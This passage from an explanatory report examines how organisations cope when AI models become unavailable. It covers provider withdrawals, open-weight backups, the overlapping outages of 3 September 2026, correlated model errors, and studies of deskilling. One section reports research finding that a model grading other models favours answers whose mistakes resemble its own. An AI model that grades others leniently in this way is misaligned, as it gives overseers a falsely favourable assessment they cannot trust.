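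The planned cut-off therefore does not show how developers would have coped. It does show that a provider's decision can be open to negotiation, unlike a mechanical failure such as a burnt-out motor. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays speculation that the company did not want to lose revenue from a popular tool shortly before selling shares to the public. If so, competition for customers gave Cursor some protection. A school or small clinic that lost access in a similar dispute would have much less bargaining power than SpaceX.

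### Routine retirements

Most withdrawals involve no dispute, because providers regularly retire old models. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model. After 11 December, any program that still calls one of them gets an error, because OpenAI does not redirect the request to a newer model.

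TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for programmers, says that changing the model's name is enough for most code. But the new models accept different settings for how much reasoning to do before answering, so a request with an old setting may fail. One of the new models also requires a different version of the API to use outside tools.

*Fine-tuned* models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, are harder to replace. The examples might be thousands of past letters that show the firm's style. A fine-tuned model stops working on the same day as the model it came from. A customer that has kept the examples can train a new version, but it has to pay for the training and check the results again.

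The replacement can also cost more. Providers charge by the *token*, a short piece of text, at different prices for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes. Suppose a company uses GPT-5 mini to sort customer complaints, and each month sends a billion tokens and receives 100 million. At the prices TecAdmin lists, it pays $450 a month. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost $1,500. A smaller new model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost only $150 and may well be good enough for sorting complaints, but the company can find out only by testing it. If testing takes a programmer a few days, it could cost more than the $1,350 the company would save in the first month by using Luna instead of Terra, but probably much less than the $16,200 it would save in a year.

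These retirements and the three disputes differed most in how much warning customers had and whether an alternative was ready:

| Withdrawal | Notice | Alternative when notice came | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Under 5 hours | Older Claude models and competitors' models | Back after 19 days |
| Claude at the Pentagon | 180 days | None running on classified networks | Use ended after 213 days |
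| OpenAI's models in Cursor | 76 days | Other companies' models in the same program | Never took effect |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 6 months | Newer OpenAI models | Retirement set for 11 December |

The Pentagon had the hardest change, although it had almost as much notice as OpenAI's customers. It began its 180 days with no second model on its classified networks, while OpenAI's customers could use their notice to start testing a replacement immediately. None of these cases shows what happens when several providers fail at the same time, which the outages of 3 September 2026 suggested could happen.

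### Open-weight models in reserve

A customer can avoid depending on any provider's permission by keeping a copy of an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these models lag behind the best closed ones by about four months. The *International AI Safety Report* had earlier estimated a lag of less than a year.

Based on Epoch AI's figure, an organisation that lost every closed model on 12 June 2026 could have run an open model roughly as good as the best model of mid-February. People were already doing useful work with AI in February, so for most purposes this would have been a setback of only about four months. Some uses are more sensitive to delay. For example, four months might be a long time for a company defending its network against attackers who have the newest models.

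The lag is also an average, and models with similar test scores may still behave differently. An open-weight model could match an older closed model at mathematics but be worse at following a hospital's instructions for summarising patient records. The lag could grow if developers stopped publishing new open-weight models, because a reserve model would then fall further behind each month.

Running one of the larger models takes serious equipment. The computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory, and the amount it needs is roughly

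$$\text{memory in gigabytes} = \text{weights in billions} \times \frac{\text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

The largest open-weight models have about a trillion weights. Even compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, which usually reduces accuracy a little, such a model takes up 500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone takes seven of them. Running the model also takes memory for the text it is processing, so in practice it requires a server with at least eight. A model with 70 billion weights takes up only 35 gigabytes at the same compression and fits on one H100, but it is generally less capable.

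One server can also handle only so many requests at once. A town council might manage with a single machine, but a bank that normally sends millions of requests a day would need many, and would have to pay for them while they stood idle. The bank would also need staff who could run the model, and would have to test its own prompts on the model beforehand. Without these preparations, it could not readily use a downloaded model as a fallback.

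Renting is cheaper, since many companies host open-weight models and charge by the token. A customer can switch hosts and keep the same model, so its prompts should work much as before. This was impossible with Fable 5, because every company that sold it relied on Anthropic's permission. But a customer who rents again depends on remote access, which a government order or an internet failure could cut off.

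The developer's nationality can also be an obstacle, since several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A German manufacturer might accept one as a backup after checking it, but the Pentagon would be very unlikely to. The open-weight models available to an organisation with strict supplier rules may therefore lag by more than four months.

### Rewriting the software around a model

Much of the work at the Pentagon was in software that people had built around Claude, and AI writes software well. If a firm loses one company's AI, it can ask another company's AI to convert the prompts, rewrite the connections and test the result. AI may therefore reduce the work of replacing AI, which is an argument against Kaminov that did not apply to earlier technologies.

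In July 2026, it took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. Companies often put off rewriting a large program in a new language for years, because it takes a lot of skilled labour and adds nothing that customers can see. If AI can cut this work to days, a firm that has built its software around one supplier is less stuck with that supplier than it used to be.

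A port is a favourable case for AI, though. The old program shows what the new one should do, so engineers can run the same tests on both. A firm that moves from one AI model to another has no such standard for much of its work. Two models may summarise the same intelligence report differently, and somebody has to decide whether the second summary is good enough. Anthropic, which owns Bun, also has the best tools and staff for a port, and an ordinary company might take much longer.

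Faster programming also does little to speed up the other parts of a switch. Suppose moving to a new model takes 6 months of rewriting code followed by 12 months of certification. If AI makes the rewriting ten times as fast, the total falls from 18 months to 12.6, a saving of 30%. Even if the rewriting took no time, the firm would still wait a year for certification. The switch could take less than a year only if the people who certify the system changed how they work, perhaps by using AI themselves.

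The argument also requires that some AI is left to do the rewriting. It works when a customer loses one provider, but fails when all advanced AI is gone, which is the loss that worries Kaminov most. A company that lets AI rewrite its software every time it changes supplier can move freely between suppliers, but its own engineers may understand each version less well than the one before, which would make AI in general harder to bypass.

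### Where the costs lie

Some of the difficulty of switching comes from the model itself. The replacement may be weaker, as Opus 4.8 was for users of Fable 5, or more expensive, as GPT-6.1 Terra is for users of GPT-5 mini. A fine-tuned version disappears with the model it came from. These problems are mostly modest as long as several companies sell models of similar quality. They would be much greater for a user of Mythos 5, if Anthropic is right that nothing else matches it at finding flaws, and they would grow for everyone if one company pulled far ahead.

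Prompts and workflows are partly portable. A prompt is ordinary text, so the customer can keep it and send it to any model. But the customer loses what they learned, often through months of small corrections, about how a particular model responds to it. Agents are harder to move because they also depend on the tools and permissions that came with the old service.

Connections to other systems may matter more than the choice of model. One American official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what took him four hours on government systems. He blamed the government's GenAI.mil platform, where he could not build agents or connect to his email. This is one person's estimate, and he was comparing different models as well as different connections. But if the Pentagon replaced Claude with an equally good model and left out the connections, it would still lose much of the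 benefit.

An AI model can take a long time to replace even when it has only a few connections to other software. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It was added to existing software in a few tightly controlled places and could not operate weapons. Kahn later told the BBC that the delay in removing it showed that such systems are not "plug and play".

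Certification is the clearest obstacle to switching that lies outside the model. However good a new model is, a bank or hospital may have to show its regulator that the new system is safe, as it would for a new database or scanner. But it can do this work before it needs the replacement. If the Pentagon had certified a second model in 2025, it might have moved some of its work within weeks of Hegseth's announcement. Rules that require providers to help customers leave would make it easier to move data and prompts, but they would not shorten these checks.

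Most of these are therefore lock-in costs, which older business software also has. A company that changes its payroll system also has to move records, retrain staff and test everything before the next payday. When a single model or provider is lost, premise 3 is false for most customers, but temporarily true for those who have approved only one model. AI does change faster than a payroll system, however. A backup model that a hospital approved in January may be two versions old by summer, and its provider may retire it within a year or two, so the hospital has to keep repeating its checks to have a replacement ready.

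## Whether AI services fail at the same time

An approved second AI model helps a hospital only if it still works when the first one fails. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok began to fail within 80 minutes of each other, so even a customer paying for all three might have had nothing to switch to. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that AI outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

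### The morning of 3 September

The timetable below combines Anthropic's updates, as reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), with times from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The reported times mostly agree to within a few minutes, but ITPro's time for OpenAI closing its incident is 40 minutes earlier than Engadget's.

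| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:26 | Anthropic starts to investigate errors in several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok fails |
| 6:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause of its errors |
| 7:43 | A routing error at OpenAI begins to block some users |
| 8:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 8:25 | All Claude models except Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 are back to normal |
| 9:16 | The last Claude models recover |
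| 9:55 | OpenAI declares its incident over |
| About 10:05 | Grok recovers |

All three services had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's routing error to its first fix. Some requests to ChatGPT and Claude failed while others got through. OpenAI's notice mentioned ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex but not the API, so businesses that use OpenAI's models through their own software may have noticed nothing.

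Google's Gemini mostly kept working. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) reports that users complained and outside monitors recorded about half an hour of failures in its API, but Google announced no outage. A customer with a tested Gemini backup could probably have carried on.

IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* reports that the coding tool Cursor also had problems and blamed them on Grok and Claude. Cursor offers models from several companies, but this protected users less than usual that morning because two of the suppliers failed at the same time.

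### What the companies have explained

OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error, a fault in how it directed requests to its computers. SpaceXAI (still often called xAI), the maker of Grok, said that its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had failed, but not why. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" and gave no details, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

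Many people suspected a failure at a cloud company that all three might use. Some news coverage blamed Microsoft's data centres in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no such failure in Microsoft's incident history for that day. Amazon and Google reported no cloud downtime either, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally.

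Memphis is a more plausible link, though only between Claude and Grok. Tom's Hardware reported in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 AI chips, mainly to serve Claude's customers. Constantin (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, gives the rent as $1.25 billion a month. Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. But it did not name those partners, and Anthropic did not say whether its outage was connected to Memphis.

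If Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably ran on other machines, so a single fault would have had to hit something the two groups of machines shared, such as a power supply or network connection. Most Claude models recovered about 100 minutes before Grok did. This is consistent with Anthropic losing its Memphis capacity and moving the work elsewhere, but also with a separate fault at Anthropic. Nobody has shown that losing capacity in Memphis caused the Claude outage.

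OpenAI's trouble began over an hour after the other two companies', and some people on X guessed that Claude and Grok users had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation does not mention overload, and no company has published traffic figures that would show whether this happened. Tauschek treats the idea only as a possibility. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported a similar morning in June 2024, when ChatGPT and Claude were both down and the AI search engine Perplexity showed visitors a message that it was over capacity because of a surge in requests. The surge may or may not have come from ChatGPT and Claude users.

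The failure of one service could be enough to cause an overload like this. If three services of equal size each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other two would need 105% of their capacity to serve everybody. Software can make the surge worse by resending failed requests. A program that tries four times before giving up creates four times its usual traffic when the remaining services are busiest. AI companies also have little spare capacity. Before Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it was limiting even paying customers' use at peak hours, according to Tom's Hardware.

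### Four seconds or four hours

A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several supposedly independent systems at once. Suppose each of three AI services is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. This is close to what the companies report. On 4 September, Notebookcheck found that over the previous 90 days OpenAI claimed 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT and Anthropic claimed 99.4% for Claude's website. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three services are down at a given moment is

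$$0.005 \times 0.005 \times 0.005 = 0.000000125$$

which comes to about four seconds a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cause that disables all three together. This cause is at work 0.05% of the time, so all three are down for about 4.4 hours a year, or 4,000 times as long.

Reliability engineers often calculate this with the beta-factor model. If each of n services is down for a fraction q of the time, and a share β (beta) of that downtime has a common cause, then

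$$\text{fraction of time with no service} \approx \beta q + \left[(1-\beta)\,q\right]^n$$

Adding providers shrinks the part in brackets, but it does nothing to βq.

| Number of providers | Yearly time with no service, if failures are independent | If a tenth of downtime has a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 hours | 44 hours |
| 2 | 13 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| 3 | 4 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| 4 | 0.02 seconds | 4.4 hours |

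A second provider is worth having because it removes about 90% of the downtime, even when the providers share a common cause of failure. A third removes only about 11 more minutes a year. To get downtime below 4.4 hours a year, the customer needs a fallback that the common cause doesn't affect, such as an open-weight model on its own computer or staff who can do the task.

Nobody knows the true value of β for AI services, and the events of 3 September are hard to interpret. How strongly the 34 minutes of joint failure suggest a common cause depends on what counts as a failure. If the three services each failed independently 0.5% of the time, they would take more than 500 years, on average, to accumulate 34 minutes of joint failure, so a common cause would be much more likely. But if any open incident counts, failures are far more frequent. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July 2026. If they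 lasted two hours each and did not overlap, some part of its service was affected for nearly a tenth of the month. Three companies that each had an incident open 5% of the time would overlap by chance for about an hour a year.

The ChatGPT outage was much worse than a typical incident, so the 5% figure makes the coincidence look too ordinary. The outage drew more than 340,000 reports on Downdetector, a site where users report faults, the most for ChatGPT in over a year. But 0.5% may be too low, because the companies' uptime figures seem to leave out some partial failures. The day after the outage, OpenAI still showed 100% uptime for Codex. Failures may also cluster in American working hours, when traffic is high and engineers are changing the software, which would make overlaps more likely even if the companies share no equipment.

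Even 4.4 hours a year is far shorter than the lasting loss that worries Kaminov. Engineers restored all three services the same morning. For his scenario to happen, a common cause would have to last for weeks or months, so the risk depends on how long each of the things AI companies share could be unavailable.

### What AI companies share

Cloud failures usually last for hours. In June 2025, a Google Cloud policy update with blank fields reached the company's systems worldwide within seconds and disrupted many of its services for about three hours. Cloudflare also lost several services, including one for running AI models, because they relied on outside storage that failed along with Google's cloud. A customer who had bought from both companies to be safe could have lost both. Tauschek also describes an Amazon failure in October 2025 that lasted more than 14 hours and disrupted ChatGPT, Slack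 and Snapchat, among others.

Customers can also create a shared weak point. Many companies send their requests through a *gateway*, a program that passes each one to whichever AI model is working. This makes switching quick, but if the gateway fails, the company loses access to every model behind it. Staff also lose access to all their AI tools if those tools depend on one login service and it fails.

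A damaged data centre could be offline for much longer, since repairs after a serious fire might take months. The Colossus 1 lease shows that competitors may depend on the same site, or at least the same landlord. Customers can rarely tell which buildings their AI runs in, so they may not know whether their main and backup providers share one.

AI companies also depend on similar chips. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so a flaw in one design need not stop the whole service. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the advanced chips for all three. If its factories closed, the installed chips would keep working, so no AI service would fail that day. Over the following years, providers would struggle to replace broken chips and add capacity, but customers would have time to look for alternatives.

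One country's government could cut off several AI services suddenly and for a long time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI are all American, so the US government could order all four to stop serving a foreign country, much as its order in June led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. A German bank with contracts at all four would then have no American provider left, however many data centres and kinds of chip the four used. The loss would last as long as the government kept the order in place. Of the shared causes discussed here, this comes closest to Kaminov's scenario, but the bank could still use open-weight models or a provider from another country.

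### When every model gives the same wrong answer

AI services can also fail together without going offline, if their models make the same mistakes. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic says it took time to find and fix them. Worse answers may go unnoticed for weeks, whereas an outage is obvious within minutes. A customer who asked another company's model the same questions might have noticed the problem sooner, unless that model made the same mistakes.

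*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, comparing more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would have agreed a third of the time.

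Models from the same company, or with the same architecture (the basic design of the network), made more similar errors. This suggests that a customer should choose a backup from a different company. However, Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Hospitals and banks are most likely to choose these models, so a second provider may protect them less than they expect.

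*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with simple comparisons, which is that two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right. It corrects for this with the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

where the expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would give the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 85%, κ (kappa) is about 0.57. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.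 The full measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice.

Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more similar across 130 models as the models become more capable. They also found that a model grading other models' answers gives higher scores to those whose mistakes resemble its own. A company that uses one AI to check another may therefore get an overly favourable assessment.

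A hypothetical example shows how much shared errors could matter. A firm has two models assign one of four tax codes to each of 1,000 invoices, and staff check only the invoices on which the models disagree. Each model gets 100 wrong. If the errors are independent and each wrong code is equally likely, both models are wrong on about 10 invoices and choose the same wrong code on about 3, which the staff miss. If both models are wrong on 50 invoices instead of 10, and choose the same wrong code on 60% of those, the staff miss 30.

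These findings do not by themselves show that AI is unusual, because people make correlated errors too. Some questions are harder than others, people tend to fall for the same tempting wrong answer, and doctors who trained from the same textbook share mistakes. Widely used tests also contain some questions whose official answer is wrong. If two models both answer such a question correctly, the test counts a shared error, and these cases may make up a larger proportion of the counted errors as models become more accurate. Both papers also predate the models that companies were using in September 2026.

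Correlated errors are still a problem for Kaminov's cognitive layer. If an AI misdiagnoses a fault in a power station, engineers may ask a second company's AI. If it makes the same mistake, the engineers are likely to trust the diagnosis more, even though they have learned almost nothing new. An AI outage would at least have made them investigate the fault themselves.

### Clouds and banks

Ordinary cloud customers share suppliers too, and some protect themselves against failures. In February 2017, an operator at Amazon's cloud business entered a wrong value and shut down too many servers, and many websites failed for more than four hours. Netflix stayed up because its engineers had designed it to tolerate the failure of individual parts. To do the same for AI, customers would have to know which parts their providers share. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro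 that when several providers fail together and nobody establishes why, their customers can't judge how likely it is to happen again.

Problems can hit many banks at once because they use the same suppliers or make the same mistakes. Many banks rent computers from the same cloud companies, and the faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted several banks at once. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many banks also relied on the same few agencies' ratings of mortgage bonds, and so misjudged the bonds' safety in the same way. Regulators now test how a group of large banks would cope with a shared shock. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has let financial supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical and inspect it directly. Governments could treat the suppliers that AI companies share in much the same way.

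One protection for banks, emergency lending, would be harder to copy for AI services. If many banks run short of money at once, the central bank can create more and lend it to them within hours. Nobody can create computing capacity that quickly, so if several AI companies lost much of theirs at once, their customers would have to share what was left until engineers finished the repairs.

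## Going back to human work

When every suitable AI model is unavailable, people have to bypass AI and do the task themselves. In early 2026, some Pentagon staff went back to searching data in Excel, but nobody published figures on how well they managed. Figures are available for programmers, doctors and students. In one case a government withdrew the AI, and in the others researchers or hospitals compared work done with and without it.

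### Skill, staff, records and time

Bypass requires people with the right skill, and enough of them. Suppose a radiology department reads 1,000 scans a week. With AI, each scan takes 12 minutes of a doctor's time, or 200 hours in all, and eight doctors who each have 30 hours for reading scans can easily keep up. Without AI, each scan takes 20 minutes, or 333 hours in all. The share of the work they can do is

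$$\text{share of work done} = \frac{\text{skilled staff} \times \text{hours each}}{\text{tasks} \times \text{hours per task without AI}}$$

which is 240/333, or 72%. If two of the eight have only ever read scans with AI and can't do it safely without, the other six can read 54%. That may be enough if half the scans are urgent and the rest can wait a few weeks, but not if the AI is gone for a year.

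The doctors also need records they can still read when the AI is gone. A report saved in the patient's file remains available, but a summary that the AI generated each time someone asked for it does not.

Deskilling can mean losing a skill or never developing it. A doctor who read scans for fifteen years before AI arrived may get worse at it, while one who qualified last year may never get good at it. The experienced doctor probably needs some practice, but the new one needs training, which takes longer and requires somebody who still knows how to teach the skill.

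### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 until late that month because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the public work of about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France before and after the ban began. On the first two working days, Italian programmers who belonged to a company or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a new version of their software, but the difference disappeared after that.

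The halving is less dramatic than it sounds. On a normal day only about 2% of these programmers released anything, so the result depends on a small number of releases. Their total activity on GitHub did not fall, and the ban had no visible effect on unaffiliated programmers.

Many Italians also seem to have kept using ChatGPT. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost two days' output mostly because they were looking for a way round the ban. If so, their quick recovery is weak evidence of how well they could work without AI, because many of them had regained access to it.

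A year later the same economists replaced this paper with a larger one that had a different main result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers over 36,000 users in four countries and finds no overall effect on output in the first four working days without ChatGPT. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, but they seem to have resolved fewer of the bug reports and requests that users file.

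One explanation is that ChatGPT was often wrong in 2023, so losing access to it could help beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have been a distraction. Either way, the result probably wouldn't hold for the much better tools of 2026.

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of GitHub users during a national ChatGPT ban, found the opposite for beginners. Their productivity fell by 15.2%, and they had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. The studies use different measures and periods, and both measure experience by the age of a person's GitHub account, which is a rough guide to skill. Their only shared finding is that experienced programmers kept up most of their output.

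The Italian ban was also a mild withdrawal from AI. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as programmers type, kept working, so its users had a partial replacement for ChatGPT. ChatGPT was only four months old, so no programmer could have forgotten how to work without it.

### Developers who would rather not

By 2026, some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found this when it tried to repeat an earlier experiment. It paid 57 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects. The developers submitted lists of tasks, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

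More developers than before refused to take part in METR's study because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. A third developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

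METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. But it thinks the main reason was that developers now expected AI to save them much more time.

On the tasks that developers did submit, AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for those who had also been in the first experiment and by 4% for new recruits, but both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time at all. If the estimates are right, losing AI would make the same work take 22% longer for the first group and 4% longer for the second. METR warns that the true effect is probably larger, because developers held back the tasks where AI helps most.

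Developers' reluctance to work without AI is also weak evidence that they are unable to. These developers had a median of ten years' experience and could decline a task. If AI were really withdrawn, they could not decline, and many would presumably do the work despite disliking it. The developer with the twenty-hour tasks could still do them, but would complete only a tenth as many.

### Detecting polyps after using AI

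The most widely cited evidence that experts lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps, or growths, on the screen as the camera moves. Doctors look mainly for adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced this kind of AI but still did some examinations without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, the study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. If the fall is real and other examinations were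 affected equally, doctors would miss adenomas in about 600 more patients per 10,000 examinations.

The fall may have other causes. Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The confidence interval for the fall is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Such polyps are quicker to record than adenomas, which need a laboratory test to identify.

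| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, so they may have fallen into the habit of waiting for it to mark a polyp. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so any such habit might have faded. That would be encouraging for anyone who needs to bypass AI, because losing it entirely is much more like the Norwegian trial. But nobody has tested this explanation by following the same doctors week by week after they stop using AI.

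The Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss of skill either. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of these six doctors did worse afterwards and three did better. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than thirty examinations in the last phase. They also had about 17 months more experience by then, which should have made them better. The AI could therefore have slowed their learning without any fall in the figures.

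### People who never learn the task

Experiments on learners are more consistent, and mostly show that people learn less when AI gives them the answers. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in an exam that everyone took unaided.

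Other pupils used a version that gave hints designed with teachers and held back the answers. They did 127% better in practice, but the gain did not carry over to the exam, where they did about as well as the pupils without AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes the protection these hints gave as partial.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a situation closer to working life. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest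 on questions about reading code.

The AI group was not significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. How they used it seems to have mattered more than whether they had it:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
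| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are very small, and the participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. Still, the seven who asked only about concepts scored nearly as well as the people without AI. They ran into many errors and fixed them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how the group without AI learned to debug.

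The programmers took the quiz after at most 35 minutes of work with Trio, while a professional would normally spend weeks with a new library. Those who let AI do everything might have learned Trio later, when something broke, or they might have asked the AI to fix it.

AI can also let people do work they have never learned. Shen and Tamkin cite research on non-technical consultants who could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. A company that relies on such staff can't restore their skills by retraining them, because they never had those skills.

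Junior developers describe a slower version of this in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study. AI had replaced documentation and online forums as the first place they looked for help, and most thought they were learning less deeply as a result. In 12 of the 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask anyone how to implement something or which library to choose. They still went to senior colleagues about the project's conventions and overall design. If the AI disappeared, junior developers would have to take their basic questions back to those colleagues at once, just when the senior developers had to do more of the programming themselves.

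### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues found that even ten minutes with AI can affect how people work without it. In their first experiment, 354 American adults worked through 15 problems with fractions. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%.

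That comparison was unfair, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. People who were weak at math could stay in the AI group by copying the AI's answers.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this with a test beforehand. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% of the last problems and the others 77%, and the difference in skipping was too small to be reliable. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found that people did worse once they lost the AI.

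An adult can't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so it's more likely that people got used to instant answers and made less effort when the answers stopped. They also had little reason to try, because they were paid the same whether they were right or wrong. Engineers trying to restore a town's water would probably persist longer.

### Slower work and unsafe work

A task that takes twenty hours instead of two causes an obvious delay, so the manager can postpone other work, hire help or tell customers to wait. But when a doctor misses an adenoma, the examination takes no longer than usual and the patient goes home reassured. The mistake may not be discovered for years, or at all.

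In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had lost their AI solved about six percentage points fewer problems. Roughly half of that gap came from skipped problems, which are visibly unfinished, and half from wrong answers, which look like finished work.

A firm that lost its AI could think it was coping because work still went out on time, even if its staff were missing more errors. Hospitals routinely record how often each doctor finds something during a colonoscopy, and Norway keeps a national colonoscopy register, but few offices have a comparable measure of the errors they miss. The weakness in debugging that Shen and Tamkin found is worrying for the same reason, since a programmer who can't find faults may release faulty software that seems to work.

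People can sometimes accept delay to avoid danger. The radiology department could have two doctors read every scan, but its six skilled doctors would then finish only 27% of the usual number instead of 54%. A department that was already short of staff might not be able to add the second reading.

### What pilots learned from autopilots

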